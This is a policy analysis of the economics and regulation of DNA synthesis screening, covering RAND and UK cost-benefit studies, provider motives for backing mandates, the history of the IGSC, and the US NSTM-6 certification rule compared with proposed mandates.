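The share is small partly because EU screening could not prevent most of the risk. RAND attributes about half the risk to accidents and half to attacks. About half the accidental risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, whose orders would pass screening. Some attackers would know nothing about screening and order from any provider. Others would look for a provider that doesn't screen, first in the EU and then abroad. RAND estimates that mandatory screening would stop 35 per cent of attacks, compared with 6 per cent under the conditional option and 1 per cent under the voluntary one.

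To allow for uncertainty, RAND ran its model 1,000 times, drawing different values for more than 200 inputs in each run. In 90 per cent of the runs, the average net benefit of mandatory screening was between −€0.4 billion and €14 billion a year. About 7 per cent of all runs produced a loss, mostly because they assumed a very low risk of a pandemic.

RAND also calculated when the costs of mandatory screening would exceed its benefits. This would happen if more than 11 per cent of research stopped or left the EU (RAND expects 0.6 per cent), if fewer than 20 per cent of orders complied, or if the annual chance of a pandemic were below 0.06 per cent. The last threshold looks too low. RAND's sensitivity analysis implies that benefits are almost proportional to the risk of a pandemic, and in 2036 they are five to six times the costs. On those figures, the policy would break even at a risk of about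 0.14 per cent. That is still well below 1 per cent, but the experts' estimates would need to be too high by a factor of seven, rather than seventeen, for costs to exceed benefits.

The table understates how uncertain these costs are. RAND's estimate for providers under mandatory screening ranges from €30 million to €870 million a year. The study draws on only three provider interviews, and RAND says it could not fully separate costs for small firms from those for large ones.

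### The British estimate

A British study found a smaller return, of £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published the study in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). IFP puts the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years. Together, these figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million.

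The British and EU studies both find that screening is worth its cost, but they are not independent evidence. RAND adapted the British model for the EU study, and Richard Bruns co-wrote both studies. If the shared model overstates the risk of a pandemic, both studies will overstate the value of screening.

The EU's larger size may explain part of the difference between the two returns. A pandemic would harm the whole world, but each study counts only the harm to its own region. The EU has more people and a larger economy than the UK, so more of the benefit from preventing a pandemic would fall within its borders. RAND also notes that Britain's net benefit would be six times higher if screening improved worldwide, and it expects EU benefits to grow by about half if an EU mandate leads international providers to screen their other customers.

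Hovde and colleagues expect a broadly similar return in the United States, and they think it might be higher because large American providers can spread fixed costs over more orders.

### Why a provider that screens alone can lose orders

The benefits in both studies go to people who avoid illness and to economies that avoid disruption, and providers receive almost none of them. If a provider handled 1 per cent of the EU market and paid 1 per cent of the providers' costs, mandatory screening would cost it about €2.7 million a year. Its share of the €4.1 billion in avoided harm would bring it no revenue, because customers don't pay extra to prevent a pandemic.

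A provider could still have a selfish reason to screen if careless companies had to pay for the damage they caused, but IFP doubts that this threat is strong enough. Without good records, investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its manufacturer. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon either, so providers tend to see the risk as small.

Protecting their reputations is another reason for providers to screen. But Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives fear even a near miss could damage the whole industry. A provider that screens could therefore still be harmed by the mistake of a rival that doesn't.

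A provider that screens alone has to absorb the cost or charge more than its rivals. Suppose it makes $25 profit on the $126 gene and screening costs $2. If it absorbs the cost, its profit on each order falls by 8 per cent. If it raises the price by $2 instead, it still makes $25 per order, but it earns less overall than if it had absorbed the cost when more than 8 per cent of customers leave. If screening costs $10, that threshold is 40 per cent. If the price and profit then halved, absorbing the $10 would take 80 per cent of the profit. These figures are invented, but they show why a cost that looks trivial beside a research budget can be serious for a provider.

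Even if a provider absorbs the cost of screening, customers still face delays. Some RAND interviewees thought explaining the reasons for screening would help keep them, but others expected customers with strict deadlines to leave anyway. Most of the providers favoured a screening mandate, partly because they felt unable to compete with companies that don't screen.

Customers have many other providers to choose from. RAND cites an IBBIS survey of 1,000 companies in 81 countries, which found 69 known to screen and 16 known not to. The practices of the rest were largely unknown.

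Screening by one provider also does little to reduce the risk while many others don't screen. IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model how the risk changes as more providers screen. In the model, raising the share that screen from 10 to 20 per cent made almost no difference, because a determined attacker could easily find another supplier. Screening became much more effective once the share passed 50 to 60 per cent. The first providers to screen therefore face the greatest competitive disadvantage and reduce the risk the least.

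The disadvantage is smaller for providers of long or unusually complex DNA. Hovde and colleagues argue that screening is a small part of these firms' costs because their products are expensive and hard to make. Many of them also work closely with customers on each design, so they already know who is ordering and why. The four largest bulk suppliers, IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher, can spread the cost of staff and systems over many orders. Small firms that sell cheap DNA lack these advantages. Diggans and Leproust named companies with thin margins or low volumes as having the strongest financial reasons not to screen. Free software has since lowered their screening costs, but they still have to pay someone to investigate flagged orders.

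## Why do some synthesis providers ask for mandatory screening?

Some providers that already screen want Congress to make their competitors do it too. Companies rarely ask for regulation of their own products, so these providers may have motives besides safety. The industry's history offers some clues about those motives. Providers were screening orders, and arguing about how much screening was enough, before the US government issued any guidance.

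### How providers began to screen

Blue Heron Biotech, an American company founded in 1999, was one of the first providers to screen its orders for dangerous sequences. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try out Blackwatch, a program that compared orders with the genomes of federally controlled pathogens and toxins. Epstein and colleagues note that Blackwatch kept customers' designs confidential by not sending their sequences to an outside database.

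In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. But the law covered any virus with at least 85 per cent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the related virus in the smallpox vaccine. Providers therefore feared that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a felony.

Two years later a Guardian reporter invented a company name and ordered a 78-base piece of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 bases. The reporter had consulted scientists to keep the piece as safe as possible, and it arrived at a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think providers probably took the story as a warning about bad publicity as well as biosecurity. That summer Blue Heron, IDT and five other firms formed a consortium to agree on common practices, lobby for regulation they considered sensible, and avoid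 more laws like the one on smallpox. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

By 2009 providers disagreed about how thorough screening should be. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database, and experts would examine the results. The experts' time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest providers, proposed a cheaper system in which software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper system was less effective than the screening many firms already did, and by September its proponents had withdrawn it.

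GeneArt, DNA2.0 (now ATUM), Blue Heron, GenScript and IDT founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) on 19 November 2009. In their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five companies said they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US government published its draft screening guidance eight days later, and the following January the IGSC said that the draft largely matched its own protocol.

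The protocol resembled the German code. Members compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one large public database. They also translate the DNA into the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. An expert reviews each match and accepts the order, asks for further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Customers who want regulated sequences must state the intended use, and members keep screening records for eight years. Under the 2024 version, members may sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller only if the reseller identifies the final users and shows that they comply with the rules.

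To join the IGSC, a provider has to show that it can screen. It then promises to follow the protocol but never has to pass another test, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), which counted 23 members. The protocol doesn't bind non-members, as the science journalist Danielle Gerhard points out in *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. A provider that finds the protocol too expensive can choose not to join.

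### The letter of June 2026

On the evening of 3 June 2026, two American think tanks, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation, published an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Eight of the nearly 70 signatories work for synthesis providers, according to the list in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026):

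- **Twist Bioscience:** Emily Leproust, chief executive; Patrick Finn, president; Siyuan Chen, chief technology officer; and James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity, who also chairs the IGSC's board
- **Ansa Biotechnologies:** Jason Gammack, chief executive; Daniel Lin-Arlow, chief scientific officer; and Sebastian Palluk, chief technology officer
- **ATUM:** Sridhar Govindarajan, chief technology officer

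The other signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with biologists and former security officials.

The signatories ask Congress to pass a law this session requiring screening, both for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. They also want providers to record orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a dangerous product that screening missed to its source. They want one national standard, but they invite states to consider their own rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines. They don't mention competition between providers, exemptions for small firms, or who should decide which sequences are dangerous.

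Nobody from IDT, GenScript, Thermo Fisher or the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks signed the letter. But IDT and Ginkgo had already backed a mandate in February, when they and Twist endorsed the Senate screening bill, S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). That was arguably a stronger commitment than signing the letter, because they were endorsing specific legislative text.

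GenScript and Thermo Fisher, two of the four largest bulk suppliers, appear on neither list. This doesn't show that they oppose a mandate, since GenScript helped to found the IGSC and a company may stay off a public list for many reasons. But not all of the industry's largest firms have publicly asked for a law. The support also has conditions. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cite confidential conversations with IGSC leaders and describe industry as broadly in favour, but add that the details matter.

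### Five possible motives

A provider might support a mandate for any of five reasons. Its views on free screening tools and on exemptions for small firms could help show which reasons apply.

| Motive | View on free tools for rivals | View on exempting small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Make rivals pay a cost it already pays | Accepts them | Opposes, if those firms compete with it |
| Raise rivals' costs by more than its own | Opposes them | Opposes |
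| Protect the industry's reputation | Supports them | Opposes |
| Replace many state rules with one | No clear view | No clear view |
| Reduce a risk it believes is serious | Supports them | Opposes |

A firm's opposition to exemptions would therefore be weak evidence of its motives. An attacker could order from an exempt firm, so a firm that sincerely worries about a pandemic has as much reason to oppose exemptions as one that wants to hurt small competitors. The Senate bill that the three companies endorsed covers anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA. Four of the five motives would have led them to endorse it, so their views on free tools are a better test of motive.

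The simplest motive is that providers that already pay for screening want their competitors to pay for it too. Leading companies and the IGSC have long called for policies to level the playing field, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that promotes the bill. The known supporters fit this account. Twist screens every order, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, and IDT and ATUM have belonged to the IGSC since its founding, ATUM under its old name.

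A provider that asked for a mandate without screening its own orders would be strong evidence against this motive, but none of the public supporters appears to have done so. The motive explains why a provider that already screens wants its rivals to screen too, but not why it took on the cost in the first place.

### Could a mandate hurt rivals more?

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. A screening mandate could have this effect if it adds more to smaller rivals' cost per order than to a provider's own, and the rivals have to raise their prices. The provider may then be able to raise its price by more than its added cost without losing customers, which would increase its profit.

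Suppose a mandate costs every provider $100,000 a year in audits and legal work. That is 10 cents an order for a company that fills a million orders a year, and $10 an order for one that fills 10,000. If small firms set the market price, the price might rise by close to $10 an order, and the large company would keep nearly all of the increase.

Competition between large companies would prevent most of that. In the bulk market, IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher compete with one another as well as with small firms. If one of the four raised its price by $10 when its costs had risen by 10 cents, the other three could undercut it. Hovde and colleagues argue similarly that all four could handle the cost of compliance and would go on competing fiercely.

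The four large companies could still gain customers from small firms that closed. At a profit of $25 an order, a small firm's 10,000 orders are worth $250,000 a year, or $62,500 to each of the four if they share the orders equally. That is less than the $100,000 each spends on compliance. If two such firms closed, each large company would gain $125,000, more than it spends on compliance. These numbers are invented, but they show that competition makes the strategy harder without ruling it out.

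The record on free tools gives little sign that providers want mandatory screening in order to raise rivals' costs. A free screening system helps a new competitor more than a provider that has already built its own, so a company with that aim should want good tools to stay scarce. But Twist's Diggans and Leproust argued in 2019 for public funding of better tools, which would have helped its smaller rivals too. An IGSC working group has also developed a prototype of a common test for screening systems, according to *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. A common test could help a new firm show that a free tool was good enough.

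The IGSC's database of regulated pathogens is a partial exception, because members share it with one another while outsiders have to find or build a substitute. But there is a security reason for restricting access. When the US health department sought comments on its draft guidance in 2022, some respondents warned that a public database of dangerous sequences could help someone misuse them.

Foreign competition is another reason for suspicion. Hovde and colleagues present a mandate as protection for American providers against cheaper and less secure overseas rivals. They expect Chinese companies would have to prove they met American standards or lose American customers, and they found only one Chinese company that had declared compliance with the existing federal framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* also describes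 the reward for compliance as a competitive advantage in the world's largest synthesis market.

These arguments come from policy advocates, so they aren't evidence of what Twist or IDT wants. An American provider could still welcome the advantage, especially on cheap bulk orders. Some Chinese companies already screen, so a mandate wouldn't hurt all of them. Mehta and Hopkins name BGI and Tsingke Biotech as Chinese members of the IGSC.

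### Reputation, state laws and belief in the risk

Providers began to screen at their own expense partly because they feared for the industry's reputation. They started, or organised, soon after the anthrax letters and the Guardian story. Mehta and Hopkins think the first companies to screen were worried about their reputations and future regulation as well as biosecurity. A careless rival's mistake could also lead Congress to pass a far more restrictive law than the one providers could get now.

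A company concerned only with reputation might be less enthusiastic about keeping records, though, because they could lead investigators to the company if someone used its DNA in an attack. The provider executives who signed the June letter asked for this kind of traceability. They may be confident that good records would clear them, and IGSC members already keep such records, so the requirement would change little for them. Still, supporting traceability is a slightly odd choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid blame.

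Providers' wish for a single federal standard explains less of their support for mandatory screening. Each state with its own definitions, forms and inspections would add to a provider's fixed costs, so one national rule should be cheaper to follow. When Maryland considered a screening law in 2021, the Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed it and warned of "a patchwork of state laws". New York and California have considered bills since then. But the consortium of 2006 was lobbying for federal rules years before Maryland's bill, so the threat of state laws can't have started the industry's support, though it may have added urgency this year.

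The June signatories also invited states to act, so avoiding state rules was probably not their main purpose. However, they asked states to follow existing guidelines, which would keep the differences small. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one signatory opposes a patchwork for a different reason, that customers could easily get around it by ordering from elsewhere.

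Some providers probably also believe the risk is serious. A provider that believed this would screen before anyone required it and do more than the minimum, and IGSC members have done both. Federal guidance in 2010 recommended looking only at the closest match in a database, while IGSC members had a person examine the full list of matches. Some in the industry considered the federal standard lower than the one they already followed, according to Epstein and colleagues. IGSC members also keep records for eight years, while the 2024 federal framework called for only three.

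On the other hand, the IGSC doesn't retest its members. A group mainly worried about a pandemic would presumably want to know whether screening still worked at a company that joined ten years ago. Retesting costs money and might embarrass a member, so its absence suggests that commercial considerations limit how far the consortium will go.

A company can have more than one motive. Diggans has worked on biosecurity for years and co-authored a 2025 paper in *Science*, cited by Mehta and Hopkins, on making screening more resistant to AI protein-design tools. He may support a mandate because he fears an attack, while a colleague in sales may support it because a cheaper rival keeps winning orders.

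Shared costs and fear for the industry's reputation together best explain why providers began to screen, why they want competitors to follow, and why they have little objection to free tools. Genuine concern about misuse would lead providers to act in much the same way, so we can't tell from their public statements how much it adds. There is less evidence that they plan to push out small firms.

### What would small providers lose?

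A mandate could hurt small firms even if none of its supporters wanted that. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies gain enough influence over a regulator to turn its rules to their advantage. Hovde and colleagues say that few experts consider this a serious risk in DNA screening. Mehta and Hopkins, who also want a mandate, take the risk more seriously, pointing out that larger companies can comply more easily and so stand to benefit.

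Hovde and colleagues give three reasons not to worry: the market is competitive and fragmented, free tools keep screening cheap, and regulators can adapt the rules to small firms. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, so they have a position to defend, but their reasons deserve an answer.

Hovde and colleagues argue that fragmentation would make it hard for any one company or group to capture the regulator. Yet companies can act together through a trade body, and when the IGSC started, its five founders claimed to have most of the world's synthesis capacity. Fragmentation protects better against capture in specialised markets, where small firms compete on products that bulk suppliers can't easily make. Hovde and colleagues also say that economies of scale in manufacturing have kept out more new bulk suppliers than screening has. That may be true, but a company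 that already struggles to match its rivals' manufacturing costs is poorly placed to pay for screening too.

Free tools answer much of the objection, though providers still have to pay staff. The report also makes two claims that are in some tension. It argues that screening is too cheap to keep new companies out of the market, and that a mandate would protect American providers from low-cost foreign ones. These can both be true if foreign companies lose business because they won't accept inspection, or because American officials don't trust the results, rather than because they can't afford to screen. But then a rule can exclude competitors even if complying with it is cheap, so cheap tools don't remove the risk of capture.

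The third proposal would let start-ups that work closely with their customers submit light documentation of the checks they already make. This seems reasonable for a firm that designs each order with a known laboratory, but it would be dangerous for one that sells cheap DNA to strangers online, however small. Regulators could avoid this problem by basing the lighter rules on how well a firm knows its customers instead of on its size.

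Mehta and Hopkins would rather make screening easier to buy. They recommend government support for independent companies that screen orders for providers, along with public standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that small providers wouldn't need to build their own systems. They warn that requiring outside screening too soon could shrink the market.

Their solution would give the screening companies a stake in the rules. Aclid, which sells screening services, endorsed the Senate bill, and its chief executive, Kevin Flyangolts, signed the June letter. He also co-wrote the NIST analysis of screening tools that Mehta and Hopkins cite as a sign of progress. Regulators need this expertise, and much of it will come from people who sell the product. Public test results would at least let others check whether a standard favoured one company's software.

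Providers that don't screen have said little in public about mandatory screening, so it is hard to know how many would find it too expensive. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues think that many of these providers, particularly in poorer countries, don't screen because their governments have yet to address the subject, not because they object to screening (*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 2026).

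### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

Any mandate must define a sequence of concern, and experts have argued about that definition for two decades. In 2010 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease. Federal officials therefore relied on lists of regulated pathogens, but even a list leaves room for dispute, because some of the many genes in a dangerous virus or bacterium have routine functions, such as copying its genetic material.

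The draft federal framework of April 2024 covered every sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin source. After comments from industry and others, the final version in September covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower definition means fewer flagged orders and less work for providers, but screening could miss a gene whose role in disease nobody has discovered yet.

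Lists also miss sequences unlike any already known, as Jean Peccoud, a synthetic biologist at Colorado State University, demonstrated. His team built a 12,000-base piece of DNA from a computer-generated sequence and found no match for it in GenBank. Peccoud told Gerhard that such an unknown sequence should worry people more than a familiar one. But requiring providers to investigate every unfamiliar sequence would be expensive for companies whose customers design new proteins. Mehta and Hopkins expect AI tools to make lists less reliable, and they favour standards that measure what a screening tool can detect.

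Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, told Gerhard that there is also no solid consensus on who counts as a legitimate buyer of pathogen DNA. Peccoud would place more responsibility on the buyer and less on the provider.

These disputes affect competition as well as safety. Companies currently draw up their own lists, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, so a customer whose order is flagged by one provider might get it from another. A common list would close that gap. But if regulators copied the IGSC's list, IGSC members would have little to change, while every other provider would have to adjust. A broad definition would be hardest on small firms, which have fewer people to review the extra flags.

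Industry practice has already influenced public rules. Federal officials considered existing industry protocols when they wrote the 2010 guidance, and a 2022 California law directs public universities to consider the IGSC's criteria when choosing where to buy DNA. Learning from companies that have screened for years is sensible, and copying their methods doesn't by itself show regulatory capture, but it does give those companies an advantage in any debate over the details.

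Incumbents might also use their influence to get rules that are too weak. Hovde and colleagues discuss only the danger that rules will burden new companies, but large providers save money if a mandate requires less screening than safety demands. In 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 proposed a cheaper and less thorough system, but backed down after criticism. If the largest firms had agreed on that system and a government had written it into law, critics would have found it much harder to change.

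Independent testing protects against a weak rule. The signatory writing in The Scientist argues that a regulation without audits or penalties amounts to a voluntary guideline. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill that Twist, IDT and Ginkgo endorsed would have auditors place disguised test orders to see whether a provider catches them. The IGSC has never required its members to face such tests after joining, so the three companies have endorsed more scrutiny than their own consortium has required.

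## Do purchasing rules and mandates make screening pay?

A provider that skips screening saves money and, without a rule against it, keeps all its customers. A purchasing rule requires some buyers to order only from providers that screen, so providers that don't screen lose their business. Screening then pays if the profit on those buyers' orders is greater than the cost of screening. The US government has imposed such a rule on the researchers it funds, most recently through NSTM-6. Bills in Congress would go further and require every provider to screen.

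### From a promise to a certificate

The first federal purchasing rule for DNA synthesis screening followed from an October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. The rule, a screening framework, appeared the next April. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) described screening as a way to limit the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology.

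The framework only recommended screening to suppliers and placed the obligation on their customers. Researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from suppliers that followed it (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office). A supplier qualified by declaring that it complied, on a public website or to the customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*). It could also choose its own screening software. As long as nobody checked, a dishonest supplier could keep its federally funded customers without paying for screening.

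From 26 April 2025, federally funded buyers had to check their suppliers. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to revise or replace the screening framework behind this requirement. The American Enterprise Institute notes that the order also called for ways to enforce the framework. According to NTI, the replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

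Meanwhile, the old framework's timetable still applied. From 13 October 2026, providers were supposed to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, officials still hadn't issued the guidance they had promised on how to do this (Ram 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). Three weeks after the date, NSTM-6 replaced the whole framework.

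| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | Declares its own compliance | Obtains certification as an "Adherent Supplier" |
| What it screens | Each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice | Must have NIST verification |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Supplier | Supplier and screening service |
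| How long it keeps records | Three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Covers their sale | Also requires the machine to refuse unauthorised jobs |

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both suppliers and their screening software, which should make false claims of compliance much riskier. Verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier can't ignore a warning to save a sale.

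The new threshold of 50 nucleotides brings many cheaper orders under the screening rules. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, notes that Kevin Esvelt of MIT still considers the threshold a weakness, because someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. The rules for benchtop machines also have a gap, because they cover only new machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

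The penalties in NSTM-6 are clearer for buyers than for suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A federal policy on high-risk research issued in July carries similar penalties, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Universities therefore already have reason to build the compliance systems they will need.

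These penalties far exceed what a laboratory could save by using an uncertified provider. A laboratory that places 100 orders a year would save $1,000 a year if an uncertified provider were $10 cheaper per order. If it receives $500,000 a year in federal grants, a five-year ban would cost it $2.5 million, so even a 1-in-2,500 chance of a ban would cancel out the saving. A laboratory that understands the rule will therefore buy from a certified provider unless it thinks enforcement is almost non-existent.

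The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. NIST has to write the standards and verify screening software before then, but the policy makes this work "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the funding is assured. If NIST falls behind, suppliers will have no verified software, and the government will have to postpone the rule or leave its own researchers with nowhere to buy DNA.

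### When certification pays

According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip safeguards. Whether NSTM-6 changes this for a particular provider depends mainly on how many orders the provider fills and how many come from federally funded buyers.

Suppose a provider fills N orders a year and earns a profit of m on each before paying for screening. Screening adds c per order, plus a fixed cost of F a year for staff, software and audits. Federally funded buyers place a share g of the orders. If an uncertified provider loses exactly those orders and no others, its choices are:

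- Profit with certification: N(m − c) − F
- Profit without certification: (1 − g)Nm

The first is larger than the second if gNm > cN + F. In words, the profit on the federally funded orders has to exceed the cost of screening all orders. Dividing by Nm gives the threshold:

g > c/m + F/(mN)

The first term is the share of each order's profit that screening takes. The second is the fixed cost as a share of the provider's total profit, and it shrinks as the provider grows.

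The table uses illustrative values for profit ($40 per order), screening cost ($2 per order) and fixed cost ($200,000 per year).

| Orders a year | Fixed cost per order | Federally funded share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | $2 | 10% |
| 20,000 | $10 | 30% |
| 10,000 | $20 | 55% |
| 5,000 | $40 | 105% |

A provider with 100,000 orders should seek certification if more than a tenth of them come from federally funded buyers. A provider with 5,000 orders should not, even if all its customers have federal grants, because the fixed cost would use up all of the $200,000 it earns a year.

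A provider that already screens faces a much lower threshold because it bears most of these costs anyway. If certification adds only $20,000 a year in audits, a provider with 100,000 orders needs just 0.5 per cent of them to come from federally funded buyers. IGSC members are close to this position, since they already keep records for long enough. NSTM-6 will probably first move orders to providers that already screen, as those providers wanted, and only later lead others to start screening.

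For small providers, the fixed cost, F, matters most. If a free tool such as the Common Mechanism cut F to $50,000, the provider with 5,000 orders would need a federally funded share of 30 per cent for screening to pay, which it might well have if it sells mainly to universities. But under NSTM-6, a free tool helps only if NIST verifies it. NIST could do more for small firms by verifying a free tool early than by exempting them.

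Lower DNA prices weaken the incentive for providers to get certified. If competition halved the profit per order to $20 and screening costs stayed the same, the threshold for the provider with 100,000 orders would double to 20 per cent.

The formula also shows why a purchasing rule can cover most orders but few companies. Sentinel Bio, the donor behind RAND's EU study, wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), a post published the day after NSTM-6, called the policy a big step towards the fund's goals. The policy should greatly increase the share of orders screened. But many providers are small, and in the example a firm with 10,000 orders needs more than half of them to come from federally funded buyers for screening to pay.

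### Would a provider lose exactly the federally funded orders?

An uncertified provider might lose more than that, because many universities approve suppliers centrally, and it is simpler to approve only certified ones than to track which grant pays for each DNA order. Under the 2024 framework, Rutgers required a risk assessment of every supplier and strongly recommended IGSC members. NSTM-6 gives administrators more reason to apply one rule to everybody, because it can penalise a whole university for one researcher's mistake.

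If a provider received 7 per cent of its orders from federally funded projects and another 5 per cent from privately funded projects at the same universities, it could lose 12 per cent of its orders by remaining uncertified. At 100,000 orders, that loss would justify certification, but losing the federally funded orders alone would not. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) used similar reasoning in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which urged the government to apply the rule to entire institutions and all federal research funding to speed up adoption.

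Weak enforcement has the opposite effect. If half the federally funded buyers ignored the rule, an uncertified provider would lose only half of those buyers' orders, and the threshold at 100,000 orders would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Private customers might also leave a certified provider because of delays and questions. If 5 per cent of them left, the threshold would rise from 10 to about 14 per cent.

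The threshold also depends on whether a certified provider has to screen its private customers. NTI says that a certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, but also that nothing requires a supplier with both federally funded and private customers to screen everyone. The policy's text, as NTI quotes it, only "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". If a provider may screen only the federally funded orders, it saves c on each of the others, and the threshold falls to F/((m − c)N), or about 5.3 per cent at 100,000 orders. More providers would then find certification worthwhile, but each would screen far fewer orders.

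Some providers would screen everyone anyway, since running two ordering systems costs money and a customer might lie about where the funding comes from. Esvelt hopes the policy will lead providers to do this. But a provider with 100,000 orders a year, 10 per cent of them federally funded, would save $180,000 a year by not screening the private orders, almost as much as the entire fixed cost.

A provider also has to guess how long the rule will last. A later administration can revise NSTM-6 without Congress, and a new president will take office in January 2029, about 15 months after the policy takes full effect. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years. Suppose the $200,000 fixed cost is one year's share of a $600,000 investment that the provider plans to recover over three years. If the government drops the rule after one year, the provider must recover the full investment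 from that year's orders, and the threshold at 100,000 orders rises to 20 per cent.

ARI warned in July 2025 that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the incentive to screen, and asked Congress to put the purchasing rule into law. The history of the 2024 framework supports that warning. A provider that had prepared for the October 2026 standard would have seen it replaced within a month, though much of that work should still be useful under NSTM-6.

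### What a mandate would change

A mandate would put all of a provider's orders at stake, not just the federally funded ones. In the formula, this is like setting g to 100 per cent. Any provider whose profit on screened orders covers the fixed cost would then comply. In the example, that means any provider filling more than about 5,260 orders a year.

At current prices, the provider with 5,000 orders would lose $10,000, because it would earn $190,000 after the $2 checks and pay $200,000 in fixed costs. But its rivals' costs would rise too, so prices would probably increase. A provider with 100,000 orders would pay a total of $4 an order for screening. If it raised its price by that much and the small provider matched the price, the small provider would earn a profit of $10,000.

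That is still a very bad result for a firm that used to earn $200,000. Under NSTM-6, the same firm could remain uncertified and sell only to private customers. If federally funded buyers had placed 30 per cent of its orders, it would keep $140,000 of its profit, but nobody would screen the orders it still filled. A purchasing rule therefore hurts small providers much less than a mandate does, but it is also less secure, because it lets them keep selling to private customers without screening.

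Lawmakers have proposed mandates in Washington, California and Brussels.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Foreign sellers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the US market | Would have to comply to keep American customers | Introduced in January 2026; Senate has not passed it |
| H.R. 10197 | Synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce" | Its title includes foreign trade | Introduced in August 2026; with a House committee |
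| California's AB 1864 | Providers, within the state | At most, their sales into California | Session ended in August 2026; passage not confirmed |
| EU draft Biotech Act | All providers in the EU, and researchers who buy from them | Would face pressure through rules on EU buyers | European Commission proposed it in December 2025 |

Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 on 29 January. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, according to Mondaq. It also covers small providers, though Commerce could ease their burden in its detailed rules, for instance by adopting the lighter paperwork that Hovde and colleagues propose.

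H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to merge them and enact the result early in the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to introduce the merged bill afresh. NTI would give Commerce a year after enactment to issue binding rules. Even if this all went well, the rules might not appear until 2028, after NSTM-6 had taken full effect.

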